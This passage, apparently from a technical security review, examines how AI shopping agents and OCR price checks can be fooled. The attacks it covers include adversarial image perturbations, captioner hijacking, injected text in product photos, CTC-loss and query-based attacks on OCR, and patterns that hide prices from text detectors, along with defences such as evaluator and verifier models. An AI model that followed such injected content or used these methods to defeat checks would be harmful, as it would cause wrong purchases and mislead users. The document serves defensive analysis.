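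Many agents of that period used a captioner, a separate model that describes each picture in words for the main model. Wu and colleagues tested an agent that combined GPT-4o with a captioner whose weights were public. They computed image perturbations to make the captioner output text they chose. The text appeared in 92% of captions, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the attacker had to compute perturbations on public image encoders and rely on them also working on GPT-4o. In that setting, 38% of captions carried the attacker's meaning, and the attack succeeded in 19% of tasks. Without captions, it succeeded in 10%.

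Developers add the captioner because it improves performance, but it tripled the attacker's success. Part of the difference arose because the attacker knew the captioner's weights, while the other two agents faced a weaker, black-box attack. A check built on a public OCR engine is exposed in the same way, because an attacker can know that engine's weights too.

One perturbed photo, of a jet ski with a labelled price of $3,500, made the captioner write that it was "actually the cheapest item on the page, only 500.00 $", although the photo contained no such words. An OCR engine may be harder to push this far, because it first has to find something that resembles text, while a captioner can write freely about any picture. The captioner's output also went straight into the agent's instructions, where it could act as a command, whereas a number from an OCR check is used only in a comparison.

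Wu and colleagues also tested something closer to a check, an evaluator model that reviewed the agent's whole run and decided whether it had met the user's goal. If it had not, the evaluator wrote advice and the agent tried once more. The evaluator reduced attack success from 31% to 25% when it received unaltered captions. When it received the attacked captions, as the agent did, attack success rose to 36%, higher than with no evaluator.

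The attacked evaluator approved hijacked first attempts in 21% of tasks, and second attempts added another 15%. If a rejection had ended the task, attack success would have been 21%, well below the original 31%. This supports the earlier conclusion that a check that can only veto does not create bad purchases. It is also a reason not to let a rejected agent try again automatically, particularly with advice that an attacker may have influenced. Even with honest captions, the evaluator approved 18 of the 31 percentage points of hijacked first attempts, so a model's general judgement was a weak check, whereas a price check has the much narrower job of comparing two numbers.

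Wu and colleagues tested a defence in which GPT-4o captioned each picture separately and overrode the supplied text when the two disagreed. This reduced the captioner attack's success rate almost to zero. They noted that an attacker could target the new captions too, and put an upper bound of 38% on the success rate of such an attack. They took that bound from the earlier caption test because they did not run the combined attack. The defence also required many GPT-4o calls, because 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

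### Visible text and the wrong price

Li and colleagues tested AgentTypo, their faint-text attack, on 77 tasks from VisualWebArena-Adv. Text in the image alone succeeded in 45% of tasks on GPT-4o, 37% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 31% on Claude 3 Opus. Its advantage over perturbations was especially large for specific facts. Text succeeded in 75% of cases for a false location, compared with 12% for perturbations, and in 65% for a false email address, where perturbations never worked.

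A false price is the same kind of fact. One strategy that AgentTypo learned was to disguise misinformation as ordinary page text, and one of its examples includes the sentence "The price listed is $200." On a seller's photo, such a sentence could mislead the agent and also give the OCR engine the second, lower price discussed earlier. For a check that reads the whole screen, this may be a more immediate danger than PriceBlind, because the seller doesn't need to know anything about either model.

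Li and colleagues concede that high success rates currently require fairly conspicuous text, which a moderator or a shopper might notice. They also tested a small captioning model as a detector. If it found an instruction in an image, it stopped the agent from processing that image. Attack success on GPT-4o fell from 68% to 21%. The 68% was for a version of the attack that altered the page's text as well as its images. They did not report how many harmless images the detector blocked. That number could be large on a shop page, where many photos carry legitimate slogans.

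### Newer agents

Studies from 2026 show that image attacks still work on some newer models, but their success varies widely between models. In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) built a small web shop and ran three attacks with a budget of 16/255 and 630 trials each. The reported success rates were 53% to 67% on LLaVA-1.5 and 6.5% to 15.5% on the newer Qwen2.5-VL.

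These rates overstate the attacks' success. Paredes La Torre defines success as buying the attacker's product, but each reported figure is 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so it also includes every other mistake. In one example, the user asked for pants, the attacker's product was a sweatshirt, and the agent clicked on a golf bag. Without an attack, LLaVA-1.5 failed in 9.8% of trials and Qwen2.5-VL in 1.7%. The attacks therefore lowered the rate of correct purchases by 43 to 57 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and by 5 to 14 on Qwen2.5-VL.

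Newer open models are not necessarily safe. Seip and Hein used a stronger attack with a photo covering 6.7% of the page, and their agents, including one on the even newer Qwen3-VL, usually chose the target. Neither experiment included a price limit. The attacked sweatshirt in Paredes La Torre's shop cost $7,400, so almost any correctly enforced limit would have stopped that purchase.

Commercial models from early 2026 are also vulnerable to perturbations computed on public image encoders. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 in various tests. In a shopping example, an assistant recommended the attacker's watch because it looked "more premium" than the other two.

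Text made these attacks harder. For medicine boxes with prominent lettering, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 32/255, presumably because the models read text well. For screenshots of news articles, they perturbed the whole image because a model might otherwise read the article and ignore the altered photo. A marketplace seller cannot perturb the platform's price label, so a newer agent may resist PriceBlind better than the 2024 models did.

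A model that reads text well may still fail to compare prices. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) gave agents 45 shopping tasks and secretly raised the checkout total to 1.2 times the correct amount. They instructed each agent to verify that the total equalled the items plus shipping and taxes, minus discounts, and to stop if it did not. The agent's own model had to do this price check, and the experiment did not attack its vision.

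Most agents that reached the checkout paid anyway. The failure rate was 100% for GPT-5.1, 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though relatively few runs of the last two reached the checkout. GPT-5.1 failed every time whether it received only screenshots or also the page structure, so misreading the screenshots is an unlikely explanation. It did better when Shi and colleagues raised the total to 1.5 or 2 times the correct amount. The agents could also follow a similar rule about unwanted items in the cart, where failures fell from 100% to between 11% and 27%. The problem seems to be that the agents don't reliably do the sum before clicking. Ordinary code does this well once it has the numbers.

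Another option, described in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), is to use a second model as a verifier. This model, typically from a different vendor, receives the screenshot and the first model's output and flags mismatches. The rationale, as with separate OCR, is that a perturbation computed against one model is less likely to fool both. A related verifier compares the first model's findings with the page structure, but according to the paper, attackers who control an HTML advertisement can rewrite the structure to get past it. These verifiers look for disguised or misidentified elements, but they are not OCR engines and do not enforce a spending limit.

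A simple OCR check would also have missed some overcharges in Shi and colleagues' test. If an item costs $40 and the page inflates the total to $48, a user with a $50 limit is overcharged by $8, but the check passes because the total is within the limit. To catch this, the engine would have to read every line of the bill, and the parser would have to tell the subtotal, delivery charge, tax and discount apart.

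## Experiments attacking text recognisers whose weights are known

None of the shopping experiments attacked an OCR engine. Security researchers have attacked OCR engines since at least 2018, usually with full knowledge of the recogniser's weights. They alter an image of text until the recogniser outputs a string of their choice, while people still see the original text. To use this against an OCR check, an attacker must control the pixels that show the price. A supplier who sends an invoice has that control, but a marketplace seller usually does not.

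### How an attacker computes a misreading

Suppose a label shows $79 and the user's limit is $50. With only three positions and three possible outputs, and leaving out the dollar sign, a line recogniser's probabilities might be:

| Output | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| blank (–) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Once the decoder has merged repeats and deleted blanks, five sequences spell 79. Their probabilities add up to:

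p(79) = p(7,7,9) + p(7,9,9) + p(7,–,9) + p(7,9,–) + p(–,7,9)

= 0.192 + 0.192 + 0.256 + 0.024 + 0.024 = 0.688

Six sequences spell a single 7, but their probabilities add up to only 0.09. The recogniser therefore outputs 79.

The CTC loss (connectionist temporal classification) is the negative logarithm of such a total:

L_CTC(f(x), t) = −log p(t | x)

Here f(x) is the table of probabilities that the network f produces for image x. The loss is 0.37 for "79" and 2.41 for "7". Developers train the network by adjusting its weights to lower the loss for the correct string, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to lower the loss for a wrong string.

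In the example, the attacker would only need to blur the second digit so that the 9 and the blank swap probabilities at position 3. The total for "7" would rise to 0.503 and the total for "79" would fall to 0.275. The engine would then read $7, which is within the limit, without the attacker having to create a new digit.

Song and Shmatikov write the targeted attack as an optimisation over the altered image x′:

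minimise c × L_CTC(f(x′), t′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

The first term is small when the recogniser is likely to output the attacker's string t′. The second adds up the squared changes to the pixels, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. Because the attacker knows the weights, a program can compute how each pixel affects the loss, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Unlike PriceBlind, this attack has no fixed cap on the change to each pixel, so a few pixels may change a lot if the total stays small.

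An attacker targeting a price could make the search easier by using the total probability of all believable prices below the limit in the first term, rather than the probability of one string. The experiments described here all aimed at one exact output, so in this respect their task was harder than such an attacker's would be.

### The attack on Tesseract

Song and Shmatikov tested the method on Tesseract 4.00 alpha, then the latest version. They rendered 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as "presence" and "absence", in four typefaces, each in regular, bold, italic and bold italic. They optimised each image for 1,000 steps on their own copy of the network, then ran the result through Tesseract itself. Tesseract output the opposite word more than 90% of the time in 13 of the 16 fonts. The lowest rate was 79%, in regular Courier. On unaltered images, Tesseract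 read at least 96% of the words correctly in every font.

The changes were small. Tesseract's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so turning one pixel from white to black adds 4 to the squared distance between the original and altered images. The average distance ‖x′ − x‖ was about 3, so the squared distance was about 9. That is about the same as flipping two pixels, although the attack could spread the change over more pixels.

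The same method worked on a full page. In an email from Hillary Clinton's published correspondence, Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21", "5 minutes" as "50 minutes" and the name "Terry" as "Jerry". Song and Shmatikov changed the weekday along with the date so that the two would still match.

This single example is the closest the study comes to a price. Song and Shmatikov give no success rate for numbers. The rate could be higher than for words, since dropping one digit from "$499" is a smaller edit than turning "presence" into "absence". It could also be lower, because the network was trained on ordinary text and may be biased towards real words.

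Language software is unlikely to notice a changed number, because "5 minutes" and "50 minutes" are both normal English, and "$49" and "$499" are both well formed. Even for changed words, Song and Shmatikov knew of no automatic system that could judge whether a page of OCR output made sense. They expected any such system to raise false alarms and to be open to attack itself.

### Where the Tesseract attack stopped working

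Tesseract's reading of a character depends on the characters around it, so an altered word pasted into another document generally doesn't produce the intended misreading. A supplier who wanted "Total: $499" misread would have to compute the alteration for that exact line, and recompute it if the wording changed.

The images did not fool the older, character-by-character version of Tesseract either. They also failed against OCRopus, another open-source engine with a neural network, because it first turns every pixel black or white, which removes almost all of the perturbation. An attacker who knew about this step might get around it by pushing selected grey pixels across the threshold between black and white, but Song and Shmatikov did not test that.

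Noise was another obstacle. Tesseract rejected one altered word even though its distance from the original was only 2.34, below the average for the successful attacks. This made printed attacks particularly difficult, since a perturbation has to be large to survive printing and scanning. Song and Shmatikov show one successful printed attack, in which Tesseract read "Superiority" as "inferiority" after scanning. Its distance was 14.3, about five times that of a digital attack, and the noise is clearly visible. An attack on a screenshot doesn't have to survive printing, though resizing or compression could still spoil a finely tuned change.

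A successful white-box attack proves that there is an image close to the original that one particular recogniser misreads in a chosen way. A failed attack proves much less, since a longer search might have succeeded. Neither result shows that a seller could produce such an image for an unknown engine, because the computation requires knowing the weights and the cropping and scaling steps that come before the recogniser. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which studies attacks without this knowledge, points out that earlier attacks depended on gradients of the recogniser's loss.

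Still, the white-box assumption is plausible for an OCR check, because Tesseract's weights are public and a developer may well use an unmodified copy. The attacker would then have to find out or guess that the check uses Tesseract, which version it runs and how it crops the price.

### Perturbations disguised as watermarks

Speckles on a white page are easy to notice, so *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (Chen and Xu, 2020) hides the changes inside the outline of a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring. The attack minimises the CTC loss for the target string, allows no change outside the watermark, and caps each change inside it at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This cap equals 51/255, more than six times PriceBlind's limit, so the attack relies on the watermark to disguise the changes.

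The researchers targeted a Chinese recogniser that distinguishes 5,989 characters. In each of 158 sentences, they tried to replace one character with a similar-looking one that changed the meaning, for example turning "drive on the left" into "drive on the right". They then gave the same images to Tesseract, without using its weights.

| Where the changes were | Chosen text, attacked recogniser | Chosen text, Tesseract | Any error, Tesseract |
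|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 92.4% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Watermark | 60.8% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Watermark, darkening only | 52.5% | 19.6% | 88.6% |
| Watermark with grey filling | 55.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Edges of the characters | 87.3% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
| Plain watermark, nothing computed | – | – | 17.1% |

Restricting the changes to a watermark made the attack less reliable. Chen and Xu attribute this partly to the watermark's fixed position in the middle of the line. Changes along the edges of the characters worked nearly as well as changes anywhere, and they look like a printing defect.

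On Tesseract, the chosen text appeared in at most about a fifth of cases, but the engine misread nearly every image in some way. Most of these misreadings would probably help an attacker only against a fail-open check. Four rather different attacks each produced the chosen text for 30 or 31 of 158 sentences (19% to 20%). The same sentences may have been easy each time, but the paper does not give results for individual sentences.

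Chen and Xu also made the recogniser misread numbers, such as a driving licence number that it output as NAL12505717 instead of NHL12506717. In a paragraph from a Chinese company's annual report, a watermark changed several figures in the output, including the first digits of the revenue from liquor and from trading. Those two altered figures add up to more than the company's total revenue, so simple arithmetic would catch the error, although a language check would miss it. A check on an itemised bill could use the same test, but an attacker who controls the whole bill could alter the total as well. The test would not work on a shop label with a single price.

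Simple filters were not an adequate defence. A median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut targeted success to below 3%, but it also damaged the text, so the recogniser misread at least 95% of the images. Heavy JPEG compression left targeted success between 23% and 56%. The attacks were not designed to get past these filters, so an attacker who planned for them might do better.

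A follow-up, *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020), improved the attack by putting the watermark directly over the character to be changed. The improved attack reached 100% targeted success on Calamari-OCR, an open-source engine, for both single letters and whole words. Even a plain grey watermark with no computed changes reduced the engine's accuracy from 100% to between 53% and 77% in four fonts, and to 7% in Courier, which has thinner strokes.

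Chen and colleagues' results on deletion matter most for prices, because dropping one 9 from "$499" would get it past a $50 limit. In the gradient version of the watermark attack, deleting a letter took less than half as much squared pixel change as even the easiest replacements, in all five fonts. They explain that the recogniser tends to classify a fuzzy letter as a blank, which the decoder then drops. They tested only letters, but the mechanism should apply to digits too.

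They also moved the watermark about ten pixels to the right, so that it no longer covered the letter. The success rate fell to between 36% and 45% in four fonts and to 83% in Courier, and the attack needed about 18 times as much squared change. Changing pixels beside a character can therefore change how the recogniser reads it, as long as those pixels are inside the strip of image the recogniser receives.

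### A recogniser that writes word by word

Not every recogniser uses the CTC loss. *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which describes attacks on the recognition of text in photographs, dates from the same early period. Later recognisers increasingly use transformers, the type of network behind language models. TrOCR, for instance, encodes patches of the line image and then generates the text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, based on the image and the tokens already generated.

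In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, Beerens and Higham (2023) attacked the smallest version of TrOCR on 1,861 images of handwriting. They measured untargeted attacks by the character error rate, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the true text. The rate can exceed 1 when the output contains a lot of extra text. Perturbations too small to see raised the rate above 1, which means the output had become nonsense.

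In the targeted test, each attack had to replace one randomly chosen token with the model's tenth most likely choice and leave the rest of the line unchanged. The best method succeeded on 25.7% of images, and the other two on 8.5% and 8.4%. In one successful example outside the main test, TrOCR read "not" as "now" in the sentence "A robot may not injure a human being".

Untargeted attacks were easier because almost any wrong output counts as a success. Beerens and Higham found that the smallest change that altered a token nearly always produced the model's second choice, whereas the targeted test required its tenth. The targeted attack also had to leave every other token unchanged. Since each token depends on the earlier ones, one wrong token early in the line can change the ones after it, which helps an untargeted attack but makes it harder to produce a particular string.

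The 25.7% is not necessarily an upper limit for targeted attacks. The search stopped after at most 50 steps, compared with 1,000 in the Tesseract study, and an attacker changing a price could aim for an easier token than the tenth. Results on printed prices may also differ from those on handwriting. The study does show that replacing CTC with a transformer did not remove the vulnerability.

### Recent attacks on invoices and number plates

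White-box tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern specialised text-reading models. *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attacks Pix2Struct and Donut, which answer questions about a document without a separate OCR step. Asked for the total on an invoice, such a model outputs the amount directly, so a single model performs recognition, parsing and matching.

Pintore and colleagues used real invoices and assumed that the attacker knew the model, its image processing and the question. They computed small changes to the whole page or to one region, such as a stamp or logo. In one example, a patch in the top-right corner of an invoice made a model give the answer the attacker had chosen. Changes computed to spoil the answers to several questions did not seem to work on other questions, so the attacker needs to know what the model will be asked. Pintore and colleagues say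 that white-box knowledge gives an upper bound on the attack's effectiveness, and they leave attacks on unknown models to future work.

The corner patch is a reason to prefer an ordinary line recogniser for a price check. Pix2Struct and Donut encode the whole page, so a patch in one corner can affect an answer about a number elsewhere, but it cannot affect a recogniser that receives only the cropped price. Pintore and colleagues mention payments by AI agents as a case where a wrong answer could cost money directly.

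Cropping helps only if the attacker cannot influence the crop. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested this on fast-alpr, an open-source number-plate reader. They printed a patterned rim and mounted it around the plate without covering any characters. One part of the loss rewarded a larger detection box, so that the rim would be in the image passed to the recogniser, and another part rewarded wrong characters.

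In outdoor tests, a rim designed to disrupt the plate reader cut correct readings by 49%. A second rim, meant to make the system output the plate number with two characters changed, succeeded in 13.8% of images overall and 17.8% at dusk. The attack cost less than $100, and AI coding assistants wrote all the code, so an attacker who has the weights may no longer need much expertise. Kalidasu and Ganapathy do not claim that the rims would work on another reader, vehicle or plate.

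The equivalent attack on a shop page would use a product photo to stretch the text detector's box around a neighbouring price. None of these studies tried this. The lack of changing light or camera angle on a shop page would help the attacker, but the rim was a bold printed pattern, far more conspicuous than a normal perturbation. Cropping by a known page template, as suggested earlier, would prevent this attack.

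### Training recognisers to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network less sensitive to perturbations. During training, a program repeatedly looks for the most harmful change within a budget B and then teaches the network to give the correct answer anyway. For a line recogniser with weights θ, this means:

minimise over θ the average of max L_CTC(f_θ(x + δ), t), for all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ B

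Song and Shmatikov give two reasons why this is harder for text than for ordinary image classification. The output can be any string of characters, so it is difficult to cover the attacks an opponent might choose. Two nearly identical images can also contain text with very different meanings, and the recogniser should then treat them differently.

Prices illustrate the second difficulty. On Tesseract's scale, erasing a black decimal point of four pixels gives a distance of 4, not much more than the average attack. A recogniser trained to ignore every change of that total size could not reliably tell "$4.99" from the same label without its point. Limiting the change to each pixel to 8 steps out of 255 avoids this for black print, because a change that small cannot erase a black dot. The problem remains for very faint print. If a dot is only 16 steps darker than the background, lightening the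 dot by 8 steps produces the same image as darkening a plain background by 8 steps in the same place.

Published work on adversarial training related to OCR mostly concerns components other than the recogniser. *BusiNet* (2022) trained a text detector for business documents this way, to cope with unknown noise rather than attackers. *PP3D* (2025) used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 to harden a classifier that detects manipulative web pages from screenshots and their OCR text. Neither trained a recogniser to resist attacks that make it read a false price. Beerens and Higham suggest adversarial training as a possible next step for recognisers like TrOCR, but did not try it.

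The word "adversarial" can also mislead here. In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) use it for text that people can read but models often cannot, such as mirrored words or letters blended into a picture. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on such images, and its accuracy on their benchmark rose from 29.8% to 57.1%. The training may help against sellers who hide text in photos, but the benchmark does not test perturbations computed from a model's weights. Accuracy did not improve on tiny and low-contrast text, the categories closest to a small grey price.

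Another approach is to clean the image before it reaches the recogniser. Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025), in *TopoReformer*, built a network that reconstructs each character while preserving its overall structure, such as loops and connected strokes. They tested it against the FAWA watermark attack on five recognisers published between 2016 and 2019. The defence reduced the rate at which the attack produced the attacker's chosen text from 99–100% to between 44% and 88%, depending on the recogniser.

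Those rates are still high, and an attacker who takes the cleaning step into account may achieve more. Kumar and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, recognising single handwritten characters. One adaptive attack, which approximated the cleaning network when computing gradients, succeeded 81% of the time on digits and 84% on letters. They did not run this attack on the five word recognisers, whose test images contained letters but no digits.

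## Experiments attacking OCR engines without their weights

Without the weights, an attacker can compute a perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers to the engine, or can submit images to the engine and adjust them based on the text it returns. A marketplace seller may not see that text, since there is no reason to show it to sellers. The seller might learn only whether an agent bought the product.

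This protection is weak if the check uses an unmodified open-source engine, which the seller can install and query without limit. Secret weights mainly protect checks built on a closed service or a privately trained recogniser.

### Why missing weights make attacks harder

Engines prepare images differently before recognition. According to Pintore and colleagues, Pix2Struct rescales a document while keeping its proportions, normalises the pixel values with that image's own statistics and draws the user's question across the top. Donut normalises with fixed statistics and takes the question separately, as text. Preprocessing for one model may therefore distort a perturbation tuned to the other. Saving the image can weaken the perturbation further, because saving rounds colour values to whole numbers and, in many files, applies JPEG compression.

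These differences help explain why the images Song and Shmatikov made to fool Tesseract failed on OCRopus. They may also help explain why Chen and Xu's watermarks rarely made Tesseract output the chosen text.

An attacker who queries the engine itself avoids the problem of transfer but sees only the text it returns, not its probabilities. In the earlier example, the recogniser gave "79" a probability of 0.688. If a white-box attacker changes some pixels and the probability falls to 0.6, the attacker knows the change helped. An attacker who sees only the text gets "79" both times and can't tell whether the attack made progress.

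### A search guided only by the output text

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack on DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that compresses a page image into a few hundred visual tokens and then generates the page's text. The model's weights are public, but the attack used only its text output and a substitute for the missing score.

The method first turns two strings, a and b, into a similarity score:

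ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

Here M is the total length of the matching stretches of text, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings. Identical strings score 1 and strings with no characters in common score 0. "$499" and "$49" share the three characters "$49", so they score 6/7, or about 0.86. The goal of an untargeted attack is to lower the similarity between the current output and the original one. In a targeted attack, the goal is to raise the similarity between the output and the attacker's text, so the loss is 1 − ρ.

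The program then has to find out which way to change the pixels. It generates a random pattern u, which assigns a positive or negative number to every colour value in the image. It adds a small multiple h of the pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts the same amount from another, and submits both. If the two outputs have different losses L, the difference shows whether the pattern or its opposite is more useful. The program averages the results for q patterns:

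g = (1/q) × Σᵢ [L(x′ + huᵢ) − L(x′ − huᵢ)] / (2h) × uᵢ

It moves the image x′ in the direction that should lower the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation budget, and submits the new image to measure progress. Each round therefore takes 2q queries for the pairs and one for the result, and T rounds take

(2q + 1) × T

queries. With q = 10 and T = 100, the attack needs 2,100. Testing each colour value separately would be hopeless by comparison. An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has about 3.1 million colour values, so a single round would take more than six million queries.

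The method uses the same number of queries for an image of any size, so its estimates are less accurate for larger images. For a smooth loss and an image with d colour values, the cosine between the estimated direction and the best one is roughly √(q/d). Sun and colleagues used q = 4, which gives about 0.001 for an image of that size. For a price label of 60 by 20 pixels, it would be about 0.03. The method may therefore work better on a small crop than results on whole pages suggest.

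The two images in each pair also have to differ enough for the difference to remain after rounding and JPEG compression, which were applied before DeepSeek-OCR received them. A very small h would produce two identical files. The update was coarse. At the researchers' learning rate, the first step moves nearly every colour value by about 7.7 of the 8 permitted levels, in a direction estimated from only eight queries.

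### What the search achieved

The OCR output degraded severely on some pages. On one of DeepSeek-OCR's official demonstration pages, it grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated a passage and printed parts of its instructions. Similarity to the original output fell to 0.057. Sun and colleagues chose these pages to check that the method ran, and left them out of the formal results.

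In the formal test, attacks had a budget of 8/255 and at most 181 queries per page. An untargeted attack counted as successful if the similarity fell to 0.05 or lower. None of the nine completed pages met that threshold. With so few pages, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate runs from 0% to 30%.

The threshold was very strict. If two outputs have 2,000 characters each, a similarity of 0.05 means only 100 characters of each still match. One wrong digit could be enough to defeat an OCR check, but a page with only that error would count as a failed attack in this test. However, the researchers had not finished the comparisons with random noise, blur and plain JPEG compression, or measured how much the output varies when the same page is submitted repeatedly. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage on the demonstration pages came from the search.

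Targeted rewriting did not work. In the available runs on Chinese pages, the attack left the output unchanged. On one demonstration page, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters but did not contain the requested phrase.

The similarity score may work particularly badly for prices. If an attacker wants "$49" and the engine reads "$499", the loss is only 1/7. The two strings differ by one deletion, so the engine has no intermediate string to output, and the loss does not fall any further until the attack succeeds. On a full page, the same deletion changes the score by a few parts in ten thousand. An attacker might do better by counting any price below the limit as a success, but would still have to find the first such price largely by luck.

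### Other searches that need only the output

Sun and colleagues describe their attack as the first to use only the decoded string against a generative OCR vision-language model. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) had already described a related attack on TrOCR, which also generates text. That attack added small accent marks to letters. It chose the marks and their positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates. With 32 candidates and ten rounds, it needed roughly 350 queries per sentence.

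Adding five accent marks put TrOCR's output an average of 12 character edits away from the correct text. The marks are visible, but most of the 200 people in a survey could still understand the sentences. The attacker doesn't need to control individual pixels, because the page's own software draws the accents. A seller could put them in a product title, but many shops would reject them in a price field. The search only pushed the output away from the original, so it does not show that accents could make TrOCR output a chosen number.

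Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, used output-only attacks to stop students from copying assignments into chatbots. They tested Tesseract, EasyOCR and GOT-OCR2, a vision-language model for reading documents. Their strongest search, ADBA, checks which of two possible perturbations still changes the output at a given size.

With perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, EasyOCR and Tesseract had character error rates of 4% to 5% on the attacked lines of university assignments, which the researchers considered a minimal effect. At 64/255, eight times PriceBlind's budget, the rate reached about 50% for both engines and 58% for GOT-OCR2. The attacks were all untargeted and often needed thousands of queries.

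GOT-OCR2 had an error rate of about 20% on single lines even at the smallest budget, but made almost no errors when it received the whole page with the same lines attacked. Salaun and colleagues suggest that it struggles with small crops because it is designed for full pages. If an OCR check crops the image to the price label, the engine doesn't see the seller's photo, but a model designed for full pages may then misread ordinary prices more often. A recogniser designed for single lines seems better suited to these crops.

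Crude visible changes often caused more OCR errors than the searches did. The researchers combined diagonal stripes, wider spacing and letters of varying opacity, without querying any engine. On the assignments, this raised the error rate from 2% to 100% for Tesseract, from 7% to 56% for EasyOCR and from 31% to 48% for GOT-OCR2. However, four readability experts found text with diagonal stripes unreadable, though they found text with vertical stripes readable. A shopper would also notice the diagonal stripes.

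### Hiding text from the text detector

An engine cannot recognise a price that its text detector has missed. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, designed a background pattern that hides text from detectors but keeps it readable to people, to stop pirates from copying paid articles out of screenshots. The pattern is a grey tile, typically 30 by 30 pixels, that repeats across the page behind the letters and leaves them unchanged.

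Many text detectors assign each pixel a probability of belonging to text. The researchers computed the tile using one such detector, CRAFT, whose weights they had. In each round they placed the current tile behind a batch of screenshots, ran CRAFT, and adjusted the tile to lower the probabilities across the page. A second loss made CRAFT's internal features for text on the pattern resemble its features for the pattern alone, so that the tile would depend less on CRAFT's final layer. They also resized both the text and the finished page at random, from 60% to 200%, so that one tile would work on many font sizes and still work when the page was zoomed.

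The tile was trained on 516 screenshots and tested on 80 others. The table shows how much text each detector still found, as a percentage of what it found on a plain background. The lighter pattern darkened the background by 9% on average and the darker one by 12%.

| Detector or engine | Lighter pattern | Darker pattern |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (weights known) | 3% | 0% |
| EasyOCR | 37% | 17% |
| PAN++ | 38% or 8% | 8% |
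| PSENet | 55% | 30% |
| DBNet | 83% | 68% |

Deng and colleagues report two different figures for PAN++ with the lighter pattern. EasyOCR uses CRAFT as its text detector, so its result is weak evidence that the attack transfers between different designs. EasyOCR still found 37% of the text, while the researchers' own copy of CRAFT found 3%, which suggests that differences in weights or image preparation can partly protect an engine.

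DBNet found most of the text but also marked many patches of empty background as text. Its precision, the share of marked regions that contained text, fell to 23% of its normal level. The researchers also tried commercial OCR services from Aliyun and Baidu on example images. Both located most of the characters but made many spelling errors, and Baidu's service also marked blank areas as text. The paper gives no rates for either service.

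The pattern still worked fairly well after ordinary image processing. Shrinking the page to 60% increased the amount of text CRAFT found, but only to about 29% of normal, and JPEG compression at quality 50 increased it to 21%. The pattern was less effective on tiny text, which may include many prices in screenshots.

An invoice supplier or page owner could put such a pattern behind a price. If it hides every price, a fail-closed check will stop the purchase. Hiding only one price is more dangerous. For example, a page could show a $49 deposit on plain white and a $499 total on the pattern. If the text detector misses the total, the engine may correctly read "$49" as the only price, and a loose matcher will accept it. The attacker gets a specific wrong number without a targeted attack on the recogniser. Requiring the word "total" beside the accepted price would make this harder, though a dishonest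 page owner could write that word anywhere.

### How far attacks carry over to other models

Deng and colleagues' results range from nearly complete success to modest damage, depending on the detector. Attacks also transfer unevenly between the models that agents use. In a preliminary test, Qian and Kang tried PriceBlind on four visual encoders. It succeeded in 82% of cases on CLIP, the reference encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. Switching encoders reduced the success rate but did not come close to stopping the attack.

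More recent methods transfer well on some tasks. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested perturbations meant to stop models from matching pictures with their captions. They succeeded on other models in 47% to 71% of cases on average, depending on the model used to compute them. The success rate from model A to model B could also differ from the rate from B to A. Making a second OCR engine output "$49" is a much narrower goal than spoiling a match between a picture and a caption, and none of the studies in this section measured how often that transfers.

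Older evidence on commercial OCR is hard to interpret. In *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) computed perturbed characters on one image classifier and tested them on others. GoogLeNet's accuracy on single characters fell from 99% to 2%. Baidu's OCR fell from 19% to 0% and Huawei's from 4% to 3%, but both services had failed on most of the images before the attack because the images, which placed characters on picture backgrounds, were a poor match for them.

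Many models misread text in some images even without any computed perturbation. *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) tested 28 multimodal models on text that people can read but content filters tend to miss, such as tiny, partly covered or artistic lettering. Models of different designs often failed, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggled with tiny text and with words hidden in AI-generated illusions. In *Xuanwu* (2026), a study of content moderation, four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, recovered only 14% to 33% of text blended into AI-generated pictures. Such shared failures raise the covariance described earlier, even when the two readers come from different companies.

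### Using several engines

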